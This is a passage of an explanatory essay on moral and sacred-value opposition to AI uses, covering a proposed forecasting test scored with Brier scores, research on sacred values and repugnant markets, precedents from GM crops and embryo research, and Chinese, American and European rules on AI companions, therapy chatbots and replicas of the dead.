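To find out whether anyone can forecast moral opposition to AI, researchers would need a list of AI uses drawn up in advance, including many mundane ones. The 940 occupations that Friis and Riley used would be a good start because nobody picked them for being controversial. Researchers could add consumer products such as AI companions and grief bots.

Forecasters would also have to agree on a date and on what counts as each outcome. Otherwise, someone who predicted a backlash could point to a few angry posts and claim to be right. The thresholds below are arbitrary, but forecasters would know them in advance.

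| Outcome by the end of 2029 | What would count |
|---|---|
| Moralized | At least 30% of adults in a representative survey call the use wrong and strongly connect this view to their core moral beliefs |
| Absolute opposition | At least 15% would prohibit it whatever its benefits, and still say so when asked to suppose a safe and useful version |
| Backlash | A petition with 100,000 signatures, or an organisation with 10,000 members, demands a ban and says that no benefit could justify the use |

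Each forecaster would give a probability for each outcome and each use. The Brier score is the usual way to mark such forecasts. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes its use in competitions that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015, on questions such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. The version here averages the squared differences between each probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

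Suppose that Lena and Max each forecast whether five uses will become moralized, and only the first does. The last column shows the forecasts of someone who knows only the base rate, which is how often uses became moralized in the past. In this example, people had moralized one in five of the uses on an earlier list. Squared errors are in brackets.

| Use | Outcome | Lena | Max | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
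| AI companion | 1 | 0.7 (0.09) | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.2 (0.64) |
| Grief bot | 0 | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.9 (0.81) | 0.2 (0.04) |
| AI judge | 0 | 0.3 (0.09) | 0.6 (0.36) | 0.2 (0.04) |
| AI tutor | 0 | 0.1 (0.01) | 0.1 (0.01) | 0.2 (0.04) |
| Spam filter | 0 | 0.0 (0.00) | 0.0 (0.00) | 0.2 (0.04) |
| Brier score | | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Max was more confident than Lena that people would moralize AI companions, the only use they did moralize. He still did worse than the base rate because he also expected backlash over grief bots and AI judges. If the organisers had asked only about companions, he would have looked like the better forecaster.

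The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but reports p, her expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, so she does best by making p equal to q, which means reporting what she really believes.

Organisers can compare a forecaster with a benchmark by calculating a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of her score to the benchmark's. Against the base rate, Lena's skill score is 0.56 and Max's is about −0.49. In *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a small study of English public health practitioners during the COVID-19 pandemic, the median skill score in the first round was 0.27. The study's benchmark was a person with no information, who is easier to beat than a base rate.

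The test would need a long list of AI uses, because lasting moral disputes are probably rare. If each use has an independent 5% chance of becoming moralized, there is a 36% chance that none on a list of 20 will. Someone who gave every use a probability of zero would get a perfect score without knowing anything. With 200 uses, the organisers could expect about ten cases. Even these might not be independent, because a single scandal could turn people against every kind of AI companion at once.

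Nobody seems to have run such a test for AI. Strimling and colleagues came closest by publishing forecasts of American opinion in advance and comparing them with a prediction of no change. But they forecast percentages rather than the probability of an event, so they did not use Brier scores, and none of the questions they scored was about AI.

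## What does absolute moral opposition do to laws and regulation?

If people come to see a use of AI as wrong, how governments respond depends partly on how many opponents would accept a rule short of a ban. A bill on AI companions might require age checks, warnings and independent safety tests. Nora would welcome the tests, and Iris might support the bill if it stopped companies from exploiting lonely people. Tom would see the bill as permission to do something wrong.

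If enough legislators think like Tom, they may end up with no law at all. For example, a parliament of 100 might have 20 members who want a ban, 35 who want conditions and 45 who want no rules. A bill that sets conditions passes by 55 votes to 45 if the 20 support it as second best. If they refuse to accept anything less than a ban, the bill fails by 65 to 35 and companies can sell their products without those conditions.

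The United States Congress reached a similar deadlock over cloning. Nearly every member wanted to ban the cloning of babies, but many also thought it wrong to clone embryos for research and would not vote for a law that banned only the cloning of babies. The House of Representatives passed bans on all human cloning in 2001 and 2003. Neither became law because enough senators wanted to protect the research, and the United States still has no federal ban on cloning a child.

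### Offering money can backfire

Governments often settle disputes by compensating the losers, but compensation can offend people who hold a sacred value. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises in the study, and some said they would do so no matter how great the benefit to their people. These absolute opponents made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

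In one experiment, a third of the settlers read about a peace deal in which Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no Palestinian refugees. Another third read about the same deal with an added American payment to Israel of a billion dollars a year for 100 years. The rest read about the first deal with the Palestinians also giving up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This concession would have changed nothing in practice, since the first deal already had Israel admitting no refugees.

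The money made ordinary opponents less hostile to the deal, but it made absolute opponents angrier and more supportive of violent resistance. The symbolic concession calmed them. Among settlers, it cut the odds of strong support for violence to about a quarter of their level under the plain deal. Among Palestinian students, a symbolic concession by Israel roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust.

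These results bear on the dispute over what absolute answers mean. In the surveys on GM food, many people who gave such answers made exceptions when researchers pressed them. But Ginges and colleagues asked a very similar question, and the answers separated people who reacted in opposite ways to the same offer of money. So an absolute answer can be more than emphasis, at least among people who have fought over something for decades. However, the deals were hypothetical, and few people care about a chatbot as much as refugees care about the homes they lost.

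A sacred value doesn't have to be old or religious. In The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Scott Atran, an anthropologist and one of the researchers, reports the same backfire effect over Iran's right to nuclear capability. A technology can therefore become sacred to its supporters too.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI. If the pattern holds, a company that offers artists a bigger fee for training on their work will win over many of them and enrage some of the others. An apology might do more than money to calm the angry artists. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) likewise suggests that these disputes may require concessions that acknowledge the other side's core concerns.

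### Horsemeat, kidneys and dwarfs

People can also use the law to stop transactions that do them no harm. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, Roth (2007) argues that distaste for a transaction limits markets as firmly as technology does. In 1998, Californians voted 60% to 40% to ban restaurants from selling horsemeat. The law was not about food safety or cruelty, since it remained legal to kill a horse and apparently to sell its meat as pet food.

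France banned dwarf tossing, in which customers at a bar pay to throw a person with dwarfism, on the ground that it affronted human dignity. A man who earned his living this way complained to the United Nations that there was no work for dwarfs in France and that dignity consists in having a job, but he lost. If officials had been worried about injuries, they could have required helmets and kneepads instead of banning the practice.

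Roth admits that repugnance is hard to predict. Wife carrying, a sport in which men race over obstacles with women on their backs, would be acceptable in many places that forbid dwarf tossing. But he finds that adding money often makes an accepted act repugnant. This gave him and his colleagues a way around the ban on selling kidneys. A patient whose willing donor has the wrong blood type can swap donors with another patient in the same position, so both get a kidney and nobody pays. The scheme satisfies people who object to the sale, but anyone who thought transplants were wrong would still object.

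The historical record suggests to Roth that repugnance can last a very long time, but that laws can change quite quickly once it fades.

### Europe's rules on modified crops

European law on GM crops shows how a legal system built around safety can respond to strong public opposition. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops. No law forbade approval, but several governments blocked every application. The EU then set up a system of safety assessments and labels, a conditional rule under which a safe crop can in principle be approved.

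Poland banned the sale of GM seed in 2006 and defended the ban in court on Christian ethical grounds. In 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled against it because Poland had not shown that ethics was the law's real purpose. The Polish government had earlier cited risks to health and the environment. Other governments could conclude that an openly moral ban is hard to defend.

Since 2015, EU governments have been able to ban the cultivation of GM crops for reasons such as land use, farm policy or effects on rural life, without showing that a crop is dangerous. Seventeen countries and several regions soon did so. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, a kind of maize, mostly in Spain and Portugal. Yet Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soy for animal feed, and shops don't have to label meat from animals that ate it. Governments have been much less absolute about feed than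 about cultivation because farmers would find the soy expensive to replace.

The law is loosening for newer techniques. In 2018 the court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the GM rules even if they contain no foreign DNA. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants with a limited number of edits that conventional breeding could also have produced. Plants with genes from unrelated species would stay under the old rules. This distinction depends largely on how natural a plant seems, since the exemption does not require proof that each edited plant is safer.

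### The fourteen-day limit on embryos

Embryo research is the best example of a compromise over something that many people hold sacred. After the first IVF births, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules. Its 1984 report noted that people wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed", though they disagreed about where to put them. A majority of the committee recommended letting scientists study human embryos under licence, but only for the first 14 days.

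Around 14 days after fertilization, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears. After this an embryo can no longer split into twins, so one can argue that an individual has begun to develop. It has no nervous system yet. Warnock knew that someone could defend a slightly different limit, but a limit set in days is clear, so a scientist who broke it could not claim to have misunderstood it.

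People who believe that an embryo has a right to life from fertilisation gained nothing in principle from the limit. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped all embryo research, but its opponents used up the time available to pass it. Scientists and patients then campaigned for research into infertility and inherited disease, and in 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow it. Many other countries adopted the same limit. Most of the legislators who accepted the limit were presumably more like Iris than Tom.

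Scientists also gave up very little by accepting the 14-day limit, because nobody could then keep an embryo alive in a dish for nearly that long. In 2016 two teams came close and stopped because of the rule. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days. A limit is easier to agree on before anyone can reach it, but AI companions had millions of users before most legislators had heard of them.

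### China's rules on human-like AI

On 15 July 2026, China's national rules took effect for AI services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The full text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), does not ban AI partners for adults. It also encourages providers to expand companionship for old people and care for children.

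Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the rules, most of which set conditions. Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch, and may not aim to replace users' social lives or make them dependent. The strictest ban is on virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors.

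The rules' stated aims are mainly to prevent harm and, in the case of the labels, deception. CGAIG's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University, lists emotional dependence among the risks behind the rules. Providers must also respect "social morality and ethics", but Latham & Watkins note that other Chinese AI regulations contain similar wording, so the requirement isn't a judgment on love between people and machines in particular.

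China's draft rules of December 2025, described in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, would have banned providers from simulating the relatives of elderly users, such as a widow's husband. The government dropped this ban from the final rules, which require only guidance and clear warnings for the elderly.

For many users the conditions worked like a ban anyway. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), two of the country's biggest chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, lost their companion features on the day the rules took effect. Qwen's disappeared at once. Doubao users had three months to move their characters to a sister app, and many doubted the characters would be the same afterwards.

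Li, a 24-year-old student, had at one time talked to a video game character for more than five hours a day. She said he had pulled her out of self-doubt, and that losing him felt like a breakup. Another woman had exchanged over 35,000 messages with an AI copy of her ex-boyfriend. She called this an addiction that made her cling to the past, which is what the regulators feared, but she would pay to have the copy back. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan, told Sixth Tone she would prefer better regulation to outright bans, with ways for users to save their memories and mourn.

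The fines stop at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), too little for the companies to fear. But officials can also suspend a service, and it is hard to say when a chatbot is "excessively catering" to its users. For a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, removing the feature was probably the safest choice. In a Chinese social science journal article, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules for unclear definitions and want regulators to consider users' mental condition as well as their age.

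### American limits on AI therapists and companions

American states have passed their own laws, most of which require safeguards or honesty.

| State and year | Main rule | Stated ground | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and may not sell users' personal health data | Deception, privacy | Conditions |
| Nevada, 2025 | Companies may not present AI as able to provide mental health care, and public schools may not use it in place of counsellors for such care | Deception, harm | Limited ban |
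| Illinois, 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI conduct it | Harm from unqualified care | Ban |
| New York, 2025 | Companions must remind users that they are not human and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Deception, harm | Conditions |
| California, 2026 | Similar rules, plus reminders to take breaks and limits on sexual content for minors | Deception, harm | Conditions |

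Tom would like the Illinois law best. Even a chatbot that beat every human therapist in trials couldn't legally provide therapy there until the legislature changed the law. This doesn't show that legislators regard therapy as sacred, because licensing laws also stop a brilliant self-taught surgeon from operating. They apply to everyone without a licence, including the few who would do well. The Illinois law also exempts religious counselling, although clergy had the highest repugnance score of the 940 occupations that Friis and Riley studied.

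Some proposals go further. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have kept minors from using many companion chatbots, because he thought it could end up barring them from chatbots altogether. That month a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the federal GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. The rationale for both bills is harm to children. A Tennessee bill filed in December 2025 would have made it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support or act as a companion, even for adults. As filed, it made no exception for people the companion might help, so it came close to writing absolute opposition into law.

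The European Union's AI Act appeals to principle more openly, and its preamble describes the banned practices as contrary to values such as human dignity. Since February 2025 it has prohibited, among other things, scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and using AI to read employees' emotions at work. But employers may still use AI to read emotions for medical or safety reasons, an exception that an absolute rule would not allow.

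### Marriage and personhood

In 2025 the Ohio legislator Thaddeus Claggett introduced a bill to declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent anyone from marrying one. It would also stop AI systems from owning property or running companies, and keep their owners and developers responsible for any harm. Claggett said he was less worried about wedding ceremonies than about an AI acquiring a spouse's legal powers, for example over someone's money. Idaho and Utah already deny legal personhood to AI.

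The practical reason for these measures is accountability, since a company could otherwise blame a chatbot for its own decisions. The measures do impose flat prohibitions, and the one on marriage probably appeals to people who consider marriage sacred, but they don't stop anyone from living with an AI partner and calling it a husband. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and natural features, so it was not a reaction to AI romance in particular.

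### Replicas of the dead

Laws on replicas of the dead mostly treat a likeness as property. Since 2025, California has let whoever holds the rights to a dead celebrity's likeness sue over an unauthorised digital replica in a film or recording. The rights last for 70 years after death, and the minimum damages are $10,000. New York's original 2020 law was aimed more at deception, and let producers avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. In December 2025, the state began requiring consent from heirs or executors for commercial uses.

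These are conditions, and the rights holder can sell permission. Someone who thinks that imitating the dead is a desecration is unlikely to object less because the estate was paid. The California law also covers only people whose likenesses have commercial value, so it doesn't stop anyone from making a grief bot of an ordinary grandmother.

China's Civil Code puts more weight on family ties. A single article lets close relatives sue when someone violates a dead person's name, likeness, reputation or remains. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports guidelines from September 2026 that forbid recognisable AI replicas of people without their consent.

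Chinese regulators have also drafted rules on "digital humans", which include the avatars some mourners commission. The Star's *Grief meets AI with lifelike avatars* (2026) describes a woman who had one made of her father after he died of cancer. The draft is mostly about consent, personal data and children, according to CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). But it would also ban using digital humans to distort the image of heroes or martyrs for commercial gain, as CGTN (2026) reports. This ban comes close to protecting a sacred value, because it restricts profiting from the revered dead. The consultation closed in May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the draft as still under consideration.

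### Most political opposition to AI is ordinary

Sacredness is rarely the stated reason for the laws above, and most campaigning against AI doesn't appeal to it either. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, November 2026) describes how candidates of both American parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

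Asking what would satisfy the opponents is a simple way to distinguish this opposition from sacred-value backlash. If a data centre's owner paid for its power supply and everyone's bills fell, many voters who had complained about their bills would stop. Workers who fear for their jobs may accept retraining, a pension or a share of the profits. Offering money makes sense in both cases, but Ginges and his colleagues found that it made absolute opponents angrier.

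Child safety is harder to classify. A company that offered parents money to accept some risk of their child's suicide would disgust them, so the child's life is clearly a sacred value. But many parents would accept a safe chatbot, so their opposition to chatbots isn't necessarily absolute.

The same vote can combine all of these motives. A politician who wins an election by campaigning on electricity bills may support a ban on AI partners because a few committed voters care about it and nobody else objects. Californians who had never thought about horsemeat could vote to ban it without giving anything up. Similarly, when an AI company has few users in a district, most voters there lose nothing from a ban, so small and embarrassing products are easier to ban than popular ones.

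### Should revulsion count?

The bioethicist Leon Kass thinks lawmakers should take revulsion seriously. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* he asks whether anyone can fully explain what is horrible about incest between a father and his adult daughter, or about mutilating a corpse. Most people can give some reasons, but refuting those reasons would not change their minds. Kass concludes that people can recognise a violation through revulsion even when they cannot fully explain it by argument. He concedes that "revulsion is not an argument", and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he doubts that this is always an improvement.

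The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), answers that disgust has a terrible record as a guide to law. People have directed it at Jews, women and gay men, and felt just as certain as Kass does about cloning. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people. Nussbaum prefers anger as a basis for law because an angry person usually claims that someone has done harm, which others can check. A disgusted person may only be saying that something seems contaminated.

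Torture has a victim, so lawmakers can forbid it without relying on revulsion, even though, as defenders of Kass can point out, people are right to recoil from it. The hard cases are those in which revulsion is the only objection left after people have examined every harm, deception and unfairness. IVF looked like such a case to many people in 1969, and hardly anyone now wishes governments had outlawed it.

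Such feelings can still be useful early on. The grandson whose simulated grandmother recommends a takeaway may feel appalled before he can explain that the company is exploiting him. Lawmakers who dismissed his reaction as mere disgust would miss a good reason for a rule against advertising. Revulsion is therefore a reasonable ground for an inquiry or a temporary pause, but a poor one for a permanent ban, because a ban can prevent the experience that would show whether the feeling was right.

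### Does moralizing take critics out of the debate?

Some of the researchers who measured the moralization of AI also worry about its effects. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, thinks it is harder to get these critics to "stay in the room long enough to both listen and be heard" than to get AI's champions to build responsibly. Her co-author Michael Inzlicht, introducing the essay, complains that otherwise smart people "lose their minds" when someone speaks appreciatively of AI. According to a Marginal Revolution blog post on *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a critic who keeps changing reasons is probably feeling and not thinking.

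Readers debated the essay on Inzlicht's blog, Speak Now Regret Later. One of the researchers, apparently Inzlicht, wrote that people should moralize as little as possible and stay open to evidence when they do. He gave the example of people who regard homosexuality as an abomination, an absolute rule that no evidence about gay people's lives can refute. Another reply, apparently from Oldemburgo de Mello, was milder. She thought critics could keep moralizing AI but should engage fully, because companies and policymakers can easily dismiss inaccurate criticism.

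Research on GM food gives her some support. *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) found that the strongest opponents scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest. If people who refuse to use AI also stop learning about it, their objections may quickly become outdated.

But people who refuse to use AI can still take part in politics. People with strong moral convictions are generally more likely to do so, and absolute opponents of GM food said they were more willing to engage in activism. Another reader on Speak Now Regret Later pointed out that the studies never compared critics with companies, and that it may be even harder to make companies put responsibility before profit. The reply was that good regulation can force companies to comply, but people have to ask the right questions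 and draft the rules.

Critics of AI can also object that the invitation to talk is not always sincere. In *If You're Not Going to Engage with the Problems, Shut Up*, Duke (2025) attacks an open letter on generative AI by Erin Underwood, whom he calls "a moral coward". He complains that she kept steering people who raised moral objections back to her own list of points. Underwood had written that she was tired of being afraid of her community. Duke and Underwood could each reasonably say the other was making discussion impossible.

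A deeper reply is that some things should not be for sale, and that being willing to bargain over them is already a mistake. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that selling something can corrupt it, as when someone buys a friend or a wedding toast. Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski answer in *Markets Without Limits* (2016) that if people may do something for free, they may also do it for money. On their view, anyone who finds a free AI companion acceptable has no principled objection to a subscription. Sandel could reply that the subscription changes what the companion is for, because the company now earns more if the user stays lonely.

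History offers some support for refusing to bargain. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison opposed paying slave owners to free their slaves, because payment would admit that they had owned them. Moderates called him a fanatic, but few people today would say he should have been more flexible about slavery. He also had little power, and moral condemnation was one of the few ways he could exert pressure. An illustrator facing a large AI company may feel she is in the same position, though her cause is far less grave. Britain, however, freed the slaves in most of its colonies in the 1830s by paying their owners £20 million, a bargain that Garrison's principle would have ruled out.

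People who hold an absolute view can also keep working with those who disagree. Three members of Warnock's committee believed that all experiments on human embryos were wrong, but they stayed to the end, signed the report with a written dissent, and helped shape its recommendations on other issues.
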